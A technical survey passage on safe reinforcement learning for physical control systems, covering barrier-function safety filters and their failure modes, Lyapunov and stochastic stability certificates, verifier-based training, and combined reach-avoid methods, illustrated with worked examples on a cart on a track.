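A condition on the average cannot rule out a bad step, so the guarantee is a bound on the probability of leaving the region. Let $\sigma$ be the largest standard deviation of $h$ after one step and $\delta$ the furthest that $h$ can fall below its expected value in a step. An earlier theorem, which Kaypak and colleagues build on, bounds the probability of leaving within $K$ steps by

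$$\exp\!\Big(q - (q + \nu)\ln\big(1 + \tfrac{q}{\nu}\big)\Big), \qquad \text{where } q = \frac{\kappa^K h(x_0)}{\delta} \;\text{ and }\; \nu = \frac{K\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Their barrier network has outputs between −1 and 1, so $\delta = 2$ is always valid, but the resulting bound can be useless. With $h(x_0) = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.01$, $\kappa = 0.99$ and 100 steps, it is 78 per cent. Their new theorem permits a smaller $\delta$ but adds $K$ times the probability that a single step exceeds $\delta$. It also tightens the variance term. For Gaussian disturbances and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound in the same example falls to about 9 per cent, though 100 steps last only half a second.

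The bound applies if the true machine satisfies the condition, but the planner can check the condition only with the learned model and the learned barrier function, both of which may be badly wrong early in training. The method outperformed its baselines in simulations, which is evidence about its typical behaviour but does not establish how it behaves in the worst case.

Bouvier and colleagues build safety into the policy network instead of using a runtime filter. They force the network to be affine (linear plus a constant) in a buffer zone next to the forbidden states, and train it to push the machine away from those states. An affine function is easy to check over a whole zone, so they can prove that the trained policy never enters the forbidden states. Their method needs only a black-box simulator and an estimate of how nonlinear the dynamics are. They demonstrated it in simulation on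 an inverted pendulum and a seven-joint robot arm. The guarantee holds only once training has converged, and it covers only constraints of relative degree 1, which excludes a position limit for the cart.

### How filters fail

The most visible failure is a quadratic program with no solution, which the solver reports at once. The designer must decide beforehand what the motor should do in that case, and full braking is the natural choice for the cart. At 0.5 m and 1.2 m/s, for example, the barrier condition with $\alpha = 1$ requires an action below $-1.18$, which the motor cannot deliver. No filter can keep the cart on the track from that state.

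A program can also become infeasible because $h$ was wrong from the start. Suppose the designer believes the cart can brake at 1.25 m/s² and uses $h = 1 - p - v^2/2.5$. At 1 m/s, the program with $\alpha = 1$ becomes infeasible at $p = 0.4$ m, early enough for full braking to stop the cart 10 cm before the end. With $\alpha = 5$ it becomes infeasible only at 0.56 m, which is too late, because the cart will overshoot by 6 cm even under full braking.

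Even with a correct $h$, the filter can fail because the controller acts in steps. A cart at rest at the end of the track has $h = 0$, and the barrier condition there puts no limit on the action. One step of full thrust carries the cart about a hundredth of a millimetre off the track, and in the next step the program has no solution. A small margin at the end of the track makes such violations harmless, but the filter still needs its fallback action.

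Many designers prevent infeasibility with a slack variable $s \ge 0$. They weaken the constraint to $\dot h \ge -\alpha h - s$ and add a penalty $Ms^2$ to the quantity the program minimises. A solution then always exists, but the guarantee lapses whenever $s$ is positive, which can happen even in states where the original program was feasible. For the cart at 0.5 m and 0.8 m/s, with $\alpha = 1$ and a proposal of $+1$, a penalty weight of $M = 10$ gives an action of $-0.54$ instead of $-0.775$. With $M = 1{,}000$ the action is $-0.772$. The solver reports success even when $s$ is positive, so designers need to monitor $s$ to detect when the guarantee has lapsed.

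Errors in the model produce no solver message and no slack. If the real motor delivers only 90 per cent of the commanded braking, the permitted action of $-0.775$ acts like about $-0.70$. The margin $h$ then shrinks at 0.242 m/s, while the condition allows only 0.18. The filter has approved an unsafe action and will keep doing so up to the edge of the region. Measurements reveal the error because $h$ falls faster than the model predicts. Brunke and colleagues warn that any error in the learned rate of change of $h$ can lead to such false approvals. They describe robust versions that subtract the worst possible error from the constraint, which requires a trustworthy bound on that error.

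A low average prediction error is a poor substitute for such a bound. Dalal and colleagues also trained their networks on episodes that each repeated a single random action, instead of drawing a new action at every step. These networks predicted the safety signal more accurately, but the safety layer built on them worked less well.

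## Learning a policy that provably settles at a target

A safety filter can keep the cart on its track forever without bringing it to the midpoint. To prove that a policy settles, engineers use a method that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. It replaces the question of where trajectories end up in the long run with a condition on individual states. This suits learning because a training algorithm can measure how badly a policy violates the condition and reduce the violation.

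### A function that keeps falling

The method needs a function $V$ of the state with three properties:

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; \dot V(x) < 0 \;\text{ for every other } x,$$

where $\dot V$ is the rate of change of $V$ under the policy. For a system that acts in steps, the last condition becomes $V(f(x,\pi(x))) < V(x)$.

Usually the conditions hold only in part of the state space. A system that starts in a bounded set $\{V \le c\}$ inside that part cannot leave the set, because $V$ would have to rise. At all points in the set that are at least a given distance from the target, $V$ falls at some minimum rate. A system that stayed that far away would eventually make $V$ negative, which is impossible, so the system converges to the target. It also stays near the target if it starts near it, because it cannot leave the small sets $\{V \le c\}$ either. The set is therefore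 forward invariant and a proven part of the region of attraction.

For the cart with the policy $u = -p - v$, the function $p^2 + v^2$ narrowly fails the test, since it stands still whenever $v = 0$. A better choice is

$$V = 1.5p^2 + pv + v^2 = 1.25p^2 + \big(v + \tfrac{p}{2}\big)^2,$$

which is positive everywhere except at the target. Without disturbances, its rate of change is

$$\dot V = (3p + v)\,v + (p + 2v)(-p - v) = -(p^2 + v^2).$$

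This is negative everywhere except at the target, and large enough in magnitude that $V$ falls by at least 42 per cent every second.

The calculation assumes that the motor can deliver the action. The policy requires exactly full braking at $p = 1/3$ m and $v = 2/3$ m/s, where $V = 0.833$. Above that value, some states require a larger action than the motor can deliver. The certified region $V \le 0.833$ has an area of 2.34, which is 44 per cent of the largest safe region's area of 5.33.

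This limit comes from the chosen certificate and controller. If the motor gives its maximum thrust whenever the policy's command exceeds it, $V$ still falls in every state up to $V = 1.84$. The ends of the track then set the limit, at $V = 1.25$, and the certified area grows to 3.51, or 66 per cent. Even this larger area leaves out states from which the cart settles. When the cart is at rest at the end of the track, $V$ is 1.5, yet the same policy brings it back to the midpoint, with an overshoot of 16 cm. A controller that switches from full thrust in one direction to full thrust in the other at the right moment can park the cart from every state in the safe region.

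A disturbance of up to 0.1 m/s² adds at most $0.1\,|p + 2v|$ to $\dot V$. Inside the region $V \le 0.833$, $V$ still falls wherever $\sqrt{p^2 + v^2}$ exceeds 0.224, so the cart ends up in a neighbourhood of the target.

### Switching between controllers that share a function

Switching between two policies that each stabilise a machine can destabilise it, because one policy may raise the Lyapunov function that the other lowers. Switching is harmless if every policy lowers the same function. Perkins and Barto (2002) built their learning agents on this principle in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

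Their main example is a pendulum that has to swing from hanging to upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. With $\theta$ for the angle from upright, the pendulum's energy is

$$E = 1 + \cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\dot\theta^2,$$

which is 0 when it hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. The energy changes at the rate $\dot\theta u$, so a torque in the direction of motion adds energy. Perkins and Barto designed two controllers that do this, one at full strength and one at half, with a correction that stops the pendulum from stalling where torque and gravity balance.

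The learner chooses between them once a second, and either choice adds at least a fixed amount $\Delta$ of energy. The function $L = 2 - E$ therefore reaches zero after at most $L/\Delta$ choices, rounded up, even if the learner chooses at random. The motor then switches off, and the pendulum coasts to the upright position.

They compared this learner with three others that had weaker guarantees or none. Each learner had 25 independent runs of 20,000 training trials, with a test after every trial and a limit of 900 seconds per trial.

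| Controllers available to the learner | First ten tests that reached the target | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that always add energy | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| The same two, plus constant torque either way | 96.0% | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant torque either way | 82.4% | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant torque either way, plus a linear balancing controller | 50.4% | 18.7 s | timed out |

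The guarantee helped most at the start. In the first ten tests, the learner with the guarantee took 25.4 seconds on average, and the least constrained learner took 584. After long training, the least constrained learner was 2.3 seconds faster. The pendulum hardly moves near each turning point, so it gains little energy there. Pushing briefly against the motion turns it round sooner and saves time overall, but the learner with the guarantee cannot do this because it lowers the energy. *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning* (Quan, 2026) explicitly ranks stability as the primary goal and optimality as a secondary one, which would justify accepting this loss of speed.

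The energy function proves less than a full Lyapunov function would, because it is zero in every state with an energy of exactly 2. A pendulum very close to upright can have that energy and be moving away. It then swings through a full circle before approaching upright again from the other side, an excursion of the kind Vinograd described. A small energy error also makes the pendulum fall short of upright or swing past it, and the simulation needed an extra torque to remove the excess energy. Holding a real pendulum upright would also require a local balancing controller.

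### Growing the region from data

Perkins and Barto's method needed a designer who understood the machine. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues instead let the learner improve an inaccurate model while staying inside a certified region of attraction. Their model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the next state and gives an uncertainty $\sigma$ for each prediction.

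The guarantee requires four assumptions. The designer knows a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, which limits how much the next state can change when the current state or action changes. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true dynamics lie within $\beta\sigma$ of the prediction $\mu$ in all states at once. The designer also has a Lyapunov function and an initial policy that stabilises the machine in some small region.

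A computer cannot test infinitely many states, so the algorithm tests a grid on which no state is further than $\tau$ from a grid point. At each grid point in the region it requires

$$V(\mu(x,u)) + L_V\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u) < V(x) - L_\Delta\,\tau, \qquad L_\Delta = L_V L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_V,$$

where $u = \pi(x)$, and $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of $V$, the dynamics and the policy. The left side is the highest plausible value of $V$ after one step. The term $L_\Delta\tau$ covers the states between grid points. If every grid point passes, $V$ falls in all states of the region with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

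The learner then tries the action the model is least certain about, provided the next state still lies in the region. The measurement reduces the uncertainty, so more grid points pass the test and the region grows. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, for suitably smooth dynamics, an idealised version explores everything it could safely learn about, up to a chosen accuracy, after finitely many measurements.

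Even for the cart, the grid has to be very fine. At 200 steps per second, $V$ falls by only about $0.005\,(p^2 + v^2)$ per step, which is 0.00005 at a distance of 0.1 from the target. On the region $V \le 0.833$, $L_\Delta$ is about 6.7, so $\tau$ must be below 0.0000075 and the grid needs about 40 billion points. Local Lipschitz constants for $V$, which Berkenkamp and colleagues use in practice, reduce this to below a billion. The decrease shrinks to zero at the target, so no grid works arbitrarily close to it, and the designer has to cover a small neighbourhood of the target by other means.

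In a test on a simulated inverted pendulum, a practical version of the method started from a model with too little mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning.

The practical version has a weaker guarantee than the theorem. The theoretical value of $\beta$ was so conservative that learning would have needed much more data, so the practical version used $\beta = 2$. This gives high confidence that the condition holds in each state separately, but much less that it holds in all of them together. The method also still needs a stabilising policy to start from, and Kushwaha and Biron list safe exploration without one as an open problem.

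A more recent method replaces the grid with a formal solver. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. The system has three state variables, and the solver dReal confirmed that the Lyapunov conditions hold at every state in the region under test. In a separate numerical calculation, $V$ also fell in states outside the guaranteed region of attraction, so the controller probably works from more states than the certificate covers, as with the cart.

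### Using the critic as a certificate

As shown earlier, a policy's future cost can serve as a Lyapunov function if it falls at every step. A trained critic's estimate may not fall at every step, because it only approximates that cost and usually discounts later costs.

One remedy is to train the critic to fall. Chang and Gao (2021) penalise a candidate $V$ in sampled states where it is negative or rising, and also if it is not zero at the target. In the form that Kushwaha and Biron give, the penalty is

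$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max\{-V(x_i), 0\} + \max\{0, \dot V(x_i)\}\Big) + V(0)^2.$$

A function that is zero everywhere also gets a perfect score, so training needs another way to require a strict decrease. Without a model, the algorithm estimates $\dot V$ from the difference between successive measurements, and this estimate is sensitive to noise. Theory allows some violations if they occur only in small enough clusters of states, but random samples cannot prove that the clusters are small enough.

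Han, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Control of Constrained Dynamic Systems*, require their Lyapunov critic to decrease only on average over the states that the policy visits outside a neighbourhood of the target. They prove that this is enough for *uniform ultimate boundedness*, which means that the system enters the neighbourhood within a finite time and never leaves it. The proof holds for any dynamics in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

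The theorem uses the exact average over all runs, while the algorithm estimates it from recorded steps. The average change in the critic can also be negative even when some steps raise it sharply. If 99 steps out of 100 lower the critic by 0.02 and one raises it by 1, the mean change is about −0.01. A rare state from which the machine diverges may also be missing from the data. Han and colleagues report better safety and performance than earlier algorithms on simulated legged robots, robot arms and a quadrotor, but these results are evidence only about typical runs.

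In *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) prove stabilisation from every starting state, but they need a trusted policy that already stabilises the machine from all of them. At each step, the algorithm looks for critic weights that fit the recent data and put the critic's value at least $\bar\nu$ below its value at the last successful update. If it finds them, the learner acts; otherwise, the trusted policy does.

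The proof is mostly a counting argument. The critic's value starts at a finite number, falls by at least $\bar\nu$ with each success, and cannot become negative. With a starting value of 10 and $\bar\nu = 0.01$, the limit is about 1,000 successes, or 100 seconds of learned control at ten decisions per second. After that, the trusted policy controls the system permanently and brings it to the target. The guarantee of arrival therefore comes from the trusted policy, although the learner can improve the route.

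In simulation, a wheeled robot had to drive to within 0.2 m of a target, past a patch that limited its speed to 1 cm/s. Over 25 random seeds, CALF always reached the target and had a lower cost than the trusted policy, which did not steer round the patch. A standard algorithm without the Lyapunov conditions never reached the target. A planner that used a model to predict 15 steps ahead had the lowest cost.

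A learned Lyapunov function can also filter each action, as a barrier function does in a safety filter. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, report that such a filter was active about 70 per cent of the time in their earlier work on robot arms with many joints. In their new method, the learner sets the gains of a conventional controller instead of the torques. On a two-joint arm whose friction depended on a long history of motion, four of ten training runs still diverged or collapsed to a policy that ignored the load.

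A control Lyapunov function can also help when it is built into the reward. Westenbroek and colleagues, whose work Kushwaha and Biron review, do this and find that a smaller discount factor then makes a stabilising policy more likely, whereas it usually makes one less likely. This is because a learner with a small discount factor mainly tries to lower the function at the next step, and by definition some action always does so.

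### Allowing the function to rise for a while

A pendulum that swings up has to move back and forth, so a function that falls at every single step is hard to find. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, use a weaker condition. For some number of steps $M$ and weights $\sigma_i \ge 0$ that average at least 1,

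$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \sigma_i(x_k)\, V(x_{k+i}) < V(x_k).$$

At least one of the next $M$ values of $V$ must then be lower than the current one. $V$ may rise in between, but it keeps reaching new lows, which proves asymptotic stability under some continuity conditions. The function $p^2 + v^2$ has zero rate of change when the cart reverses direction, but it falls over a slightly longer interval, so it can satisfy this condition.

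They first apply the idea to the system $x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k$ from an earlier section, whose optimal policy is stable for every discount factor above one third. An older method, which adds a correction term to the value function, can prove stability only above 0.809. The new idea lowers this threshold to 0.623 with two steps, and the threshold approaches one third with more steps. The gap comes from the method of proof, because the function $x^2$ falls at every step whenever this policy is stable.

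For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the method adds a neural network to the critic and trains the sum to meet the condition. A second network sets the weights. The tests use 15 steps for a pendulum and 20 for a cart that swings up a pole. The condition held in all 10,000 random test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart and pole. The cart-and-pole test excluded one algorithm's policy because it failed to stabilise the system from some starting states.

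If a test of 10,000 random states finds no violation, the violating share is below about 0.03 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and with a million states the bound falls to about 0.0003 per cent. This is much better evidence than a few successful runs, but an undesired equilibrium could still lie in a tiny untested area. The test also leaves out a small ball around the target, because learned policies often come to rest near the target, not exactly at it.

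The weaker condition makes safety harder to guarantee because it allows $V$ to rise, so the set $\{V \le c\}$ is no longer forward invariant. The system still converges from every state in the set, but it may leave the set on the way.

### Training against counterexamples

The designer can turn sampled evidence into a proof by adding a verifier, a program that searches a whole region for a state that breaks the conditions. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the training data and adjusts the policy and the function together. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, training ends.

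On the cart, a learner might begin with $p^2 + v^2$. The verifier would return a state such as $p = 0.5$ m, $v = 0$, where the function does not fall. Adding the product $pv$ and adjusting the weights can repair this and lead to the certificate used above.

Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced this kind of training for neural Lyapunov functions in 2019, using a solver for logical formulas over real numbers. Wu and colleagues (2023) instead verify policies and certificates by integer programming, while Yang and colleagues (2024) find counterexamples by following the gradient of the violation and leave the formal proof until after training. All these methods require a model of the dynamics, and the proof applies to that model. A later section covers how the verifiers work and how far they scale.

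Long and colleagues combine this training with their multi-step condition and verify the result for every state in a bounded domain. The table shows the volume of the certified region for three systems. Volumes are comparable only within a row.

| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Path tracking | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
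| Planar quadrotor, 6 state variables | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The certified region of the pendulum more than doubles, but the other two grow by only about 10 per cent. Verification takes longer with more steps, because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state. The verifier could not yet handle learned weights, so Long and colleagues chose fixed weights by a grid search. The policies they formally verified are therefore different from the reinforcement-learning policies above, which they checked only by sampling.

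Another way to enlarge the region is to learn where its boundary lies. Zubov's method uses a function $W$ that is zero at the target and approaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. For the system $\dot x = -x + x^3$, which converges to zero from every $|x| < 1$, one such function is $W = x^2$, since

$$\dot W = 2x(-x + x^3) = -2x^2(1 - W).$$

The decrease shrinks to zero as $W$ approaches 1, so the function itself marks the boundary. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to choose training states and to expand the training domain step by step. Its regions of attraction are 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of the baselines, though the highest ratios reflect how small some of the baseline regions were. Its verification is up to 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal.

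Some methods use counterexamples without ending in a proof. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a controller for a family of systems that differ in some parameter. Its first stage stops once fewer than 1 per cent of sampled states violate the condition and the collection of counterexamples has stopped growing. A second stage then enlarges the estimated region of attraction. The states that still violate the condition could include an undesired equilibrium, so a formal check would still be needed. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) continues the work on methods that use counterexamples and end in a proof.

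### When the dynamics are random

Under random disturbances $V$ may rise at any step, even with a good policy, so the certificate has to use its expected value. A *ranking supermartingale* for a target set is a non-negative function whose expected value falls by at least $\epsilon > 0$ at every step outside the set:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{k+1})\big] \le V(x_k) - \epsilon.$$

The system then reaches the set with probability one, after at most $V(x_0)/\epsilon$ steps on average. But the condition does not restrict what happens inside the set, so the system may keep leaving and returning forever.

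Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) close this gap in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*. They require the expected decrease wherever $V$ is at least some number $M$, including in part of the target set. They also require $V$ to be at least $M + L_V\Delta + \delta$ outside the target set, where $\Delta$ is the furthest the system can move in one step, $L_V$ is again the Lipschitz constant of $V$, and $\delta$ is a positive margin.

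The core of the target set, where $V \le M$, works like the bottom of a bowl. One step out of the core can raise $V$ to at most $M + L_V\Delta$, and to leave the target set the system must climb another $\delta$ while the expected value is falling. A standard inequality states that a non-negative quantity that never grows on average reaches a level $\lambda$ with probability at most its starting value divided by $\lambda$. The probability of leaving the target set from the core is therefore at most

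$$q = \frac{M + L_V\Delta}{M + L_V\Delta + \delta} < 1.$$

With $M = 1$, $L_V\Delta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, this is 0.8. The probability of ten such exits is at most $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent, and the probability of infinitely many is zero. With probability one, the system eventually stays in the target set permanently.

Such a certificate can prove convergence but give only a weak bound on how far the state strays along the way. In the earlier example, each step multiplied the state by 3 or by 1/4 with equal probability. The function $V = |x|^{0.1}$ falls by about 0.7 per cent per step on average, which is enough to prove that the state reaches any neighbourhood of zero. For a start at 0.5, the same inequality shows only that the chance of ever reaching $|x| = 1$ is at most 93 per cent.

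Ansaripour and colleagues learn the policy and the certificate together. They start with a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning, train both networks on a coarse grid, and use a verifier to check on a finer grid that the certificate's expected value decreases. A margin based on the Lipschitz constant extends the check to states between grid points, as in the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues. They add any grid point that fails to the training data. The verifier requires the dynamics, their Lipschitz constant and the probability distribution of the disturbance, but a successful check proves convergence from all states.

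They tested two systems with two state variables each. For a linear system with a limited action, the procedure succeeded after five rounds and about an hour. For a pendulum with random disturbances, it took four rounds and 44 minutes. Each fine grid has about four million points, and a grid with the same resolution in six variables would need more than $10^{19}$ points.

The target sets in these experiments were very large. The linear system's set covered 97 per cent of its state space, everything except two small rectangles in opposite corners, and the pendulum's covered 98 per cent. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the pendulum eventually stays out of two narrow strips, not that it balances upright. The learned functions also identify smaller areas where the systems eventually stay.

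*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) verifies probabilistic regions of attraction instead of requiring convergence with probability one from every state. This matters for a machine such as the cart, which a large enough disturbance can push off its track. Ansaripour and colleagues define the dynamics on a bounded state space that the system never leaves, so their proof that the system settles assumes that it stays inside.

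## Requiring safety and settling together

A safety filter can leave the cart stopped at the end of its track, and a policy proven to settle at the midpoint may run the cart off the track before it gets there. Several methods therefore require a single policy both to stay safe and to settle. The strongest proofs are for small machines with known dynamics, while the method that controls a simulated fighter jet has no proof.

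### Two constraints in one program

The most direct approach adds a second constraint to the quadratic program of a safety filter. Let $h$ be a control barrier function (CBF), $V$ a control Lyapunov function (CLF) and $a$ the action that the learner proposes. At each step the computer solves

$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{U},\; s \ge 0} \|w-a\|^2 + M s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,w) \ge -\alpha\, h(x), \qquad \dot V(x,w) \le -c\,V(x) + s.$$

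The barrier constraint is hard, but designers make the Lyapunov constraint soft because arriving late usually does less harm than crashing. The slack $s$ allows $V$ to fall more slowly than the rate $c$ requires, or to rise, with a penalty of $M$ per unit of slack. Without the slack, the program would have no solution in states where no safe action lowers $V$ fast enough.

Kushwaha and Biron give the program with $c = 0$, which only forbids $V$ from rising. This is too weak. If the cart is at rest at 0.5 m and the learner proposes no thrust, both constraints hold without any slack, and the cart stays there forever. A positive $c$ rules this out.

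In some states the slack is unavoidable. Suppose the cart is at $p = 0.6$ m and $v = 0.894$ m/s, on the edge of the safe region, and $V = 1.5p^2 + pv + v^2$ as in the previous section. Full braking is the only safe action, and it gives

$$\dot V = (3p+v)\,v - (p+2v) \approx 2.41 - 2.39 = 0.02.$$

$V$ rises at about 0.02 per second, so the Lyapunov constraint has to be relaxed even with $c = 0$. Relaxing it loses little in this case, because full braking is also the best action for lowering $V$, and the motor is too weak to lower it at first. $V$ starts to fall after about 0.08 seconds, and has dropped from 1.88 to 1.5 by the time the cart stops at the end of the track.

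Slack does more damage when the learner keeps proposing bad actions. Take $c = 0.5$, $M = 4$, $\alpha = 1$ and a learner that always proposes full thrust to the right. While the slack is positive and the barrier constraint is inactive, the solution of the program is

$$w = 1 - \tfrac{M}{2}(p + 2v) = 1 - 2p - 4v.$$

A cart that starts at rest at the midpoint, where it should stay, moves right and stops at $p = 0.5$ m, where $w = 0$. The slack then stays at about 0.19 indefinitely. In general, the cart stops at $p = 2/M$, so a weight of $M = 40$ makes it stop 5 cm from the midpoint, but no finite weight makes it stop at the midpoint itself.

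An obstacle can also create an undesired equilibrium. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, Du, Han and colleagues (2023) ran a program of this kind on a quadrotor that had to fly to a target behind a wall. The quadrotor often got stuck in front of the wall, where the pull of the Lyapunov constraint balanced the push of the barrier constraints. It reached the target only from starting points whose routes avoided this conflict.

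The program keeps the machine safe if $h$ is a valid barrier function and the model is accurate. It guarantees convergence only in runs where the slack drops to zero and stays there. The program suits a machine with a reliable model, known functions $h$ and $V$, and a learner whose proposals are mostly good. If the model is doubtful, reinforcement learning can estimate its errors. Choi and colleagues, whose work Kushwaha and Biron review, use it to learn the uncertain terms in both constraints for a walking robot.

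Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, impose the two conditions during training instead. The designer supplies the barrier functions and an approximate model, and a Gaussian process learns the part that the model leaves out. An additional critic $L$ estimates the discounted future distance from the target. For a batch of recorded states, the algorithm predicts the next state $x'$ under the current policy and penalises any shortfall in

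$$h(x') \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x), \qquad L(x') \le (1-\beta)\,L(x),$$

where $\eta$ and $\beta$ set the permitted rates. It averages only the shortfalls, so a state that meets a condition easily cannot offset one that violates it. This is stricter than the condition of Han and colleagues in the previous section, which requires the critic to fall only on average. But it still covers only the recorded states.

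If the policy cannot meet both conditions, a backup controller takes over. It enforces the barrier conditions, relaxed by slack, and uses $L$ only as a preference. For each task, the designer has to write a rule for when to switch. In a simulated test, a vehicle controlled through its speed and turning rate had to reach a destination among obstacles. When it got trapped, the backup controller used the largest commands allowed until the vehicle was well clear or a time limit had passed.

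Over ten training runs, the method earned higher rewards after fewer episodes than four baselines, with far fewer violations. In a second task, a car in a line of five had to keep its distance. Violations soon fell to zero with or without the Lyapunov condition, so the safety came from the barrier conditions. Because the backup controller has slack, the method gives no strict guarantee. Zhao and colleagues tested only constraints of relative degree 1, which excludes the position limit on the cart. The method is an option when a rough model exists and some violations during training are acceptable.

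### Reaching the target and staying there

Some methods that promise both safety and success prove only that the machine reaches its target. So and Fan separate the two objectives for a goal set $\mathcal{G}$:

$$\text{reach:}\;\; \min_k \operatorname{dist}(x_k, \mathcal{G}) = 0, \qquad \text{stabilise:}\;\; \limsup_{k \to \infty} \operatorname{dist}(x_k, \mathcal{G}) = 0.$$

The reach objective requires the state to be in the goal set for only a single moment, while the stabilise objective depends on everything that happens afterwards. In the double-integrator comparison, the controller that arrived earliest kept passing through the goal because nothing in its objective rewarded slowing down.

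The cart shows how much the objectives differ. If it starts at rest at the left end of the track and the goal is to reach the midpoint at any speed, full thrust gets it there in 1.41 seconds. It is then moving at 1.41 m/s and needs the whole remaining metre to stop. A controller that stops the cart at the midpoint takes 2 seconds, so it is worse by the reach objective.

The difficulty remains even with a wider goal. If the goal is every position within 10 cm of the midpoint, a cart that enters at more than 0.63 m/s will leave again however hard it brakes. The states from which the cart can stay form a small safe region inside the goal. Finding that region is the same kind of problem as finding the safe region for the whole track, but a method that only has to reach the goal doesn't need to solve it. So and Fan note that reaching the goal and staying in it give similar results as objectives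 if the goal consists only of equilibrium points. For a complicated machine, those points may be hard to find or may not exist.

### One function for both demands

A control Lyapunov-barrier function (CLBF) replaces $h$ and $V$ with a single function $W$. $W$ is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, it is at least some level $C$ in every forbidden state, and wherever it is below $C$, some available action makes it fall. A machine that starts where $W$ is below $C$ and takes such actions cannot enter a forbidden state, because $W$ would have to rise. By Lyapunov's argument, the machine also converges to the target. Since there is only one condition to meet, separate constraints cannot conflict.

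The cart's function $V$ from the previous section qualifies, with $C = 1.25$. The awkward state on the edge of the safe region lies outside the certified region because $V$ is 1.88 there. This avoids the conflict but excludes a third of the largest safe region. Certifying a larger region requires a function that follows the shape of the track more closely, and the next section explains when such a function exists.

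Du and colleagues train a critic to be such a function, without a model. The cost of each step is the distance from the target, and a crash ends the run with a cost of 2,000. The critic should therefore be low where the policy leads to the target and high where it leads to a crash. For runs of at most $N$ steps, a level that separates the two exists if the crash cost exceeds

$$c_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{\gamma^N},$$

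where $c_{\max}$ is the largest ordinary cost. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and 200 steps, this is only $0.22\,c_{\max}$, so a crash cost of 2,000 is more than enough.

The training also penalises the critic if its value does not decrease on average over the recorded steps outside the target and the forbidden states. Du and colleagues prove that the policy is safe and brings the machine to the target if this average decrease holds exactly and the critic stays within upper and lower bounds in every state. The algorithm checks both conditions only on samples. After training, the critic still classified some states at the corner of an obstacle as safe.

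The critic also cannot learn from the data whether the quadrotor would drift out of the target after reaching it, because the algorithm records each state in the target as final, with zero cost and no further movement.

The quadrotor in these tests moved in a vertical plane and received velocity commands of at most 0.25 m/s. Over five training runs, the method caused fewer violations than three other model-free algorithms, one of which did not converge within 3,000 episodes. Du and colleagues then flew the policy on a real miniature quadrotor, and it was again safer than the alternatives and better at reaching the target. This approach makes sense when a simulator is available but equations are not, and when evidence from test flights is enough.

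A verifier can prove that a learned function $W$ meets conditions for both safety and reaching a target. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses three conditions for a fixed policy. $W$ must be at most $b$ in every starting state and at least $C > b$ in every forbidden state, and from every state outside the target with $W \le b$, the next step must lower $W$ by at least $\epsilon$. If $W$ is also never negative, the machine reaches the target within $b/\epsilon$ steps without entering a forbidden state. For $b = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 100 steps.

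The conditions cover only one step, so a verifier can check them with one copy of the policy network, whereas checking a long run directly would need one copy per step. Training and verifying such a function are still hard for complex machines. Mandal and colleagues simplify the task by fixing $W$ to constants in the target and in the forbidden states, so the network has to learn only its values in the remaining states. They also divide large problems among a sequence of certificates that the verifier checks together.

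They used these techniques to verify a policy for docking a spacecraft, including a nonlinear speed limit. The proof covers every starting state in the certified set, but the model has no disturbances. The third condition also stops applying once the spacecraft is in the target, so the proof does not rule out the spacecraft flying through the target and hitting something beyond it. That is acceptable for docking if contact ends the task, but not for a drone that has to hover.

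*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) handles random disturbances by learning a policy together with a function that bounds the probability of failure. Let $q$ be the required probability of success. The function must be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 in every starting state, and at least $1/(1-q)$ in every forbidden state. In every state outside the target where the function is at most $1/(1-q)$, its expected value must fall by at least $\epsilon$ per step.

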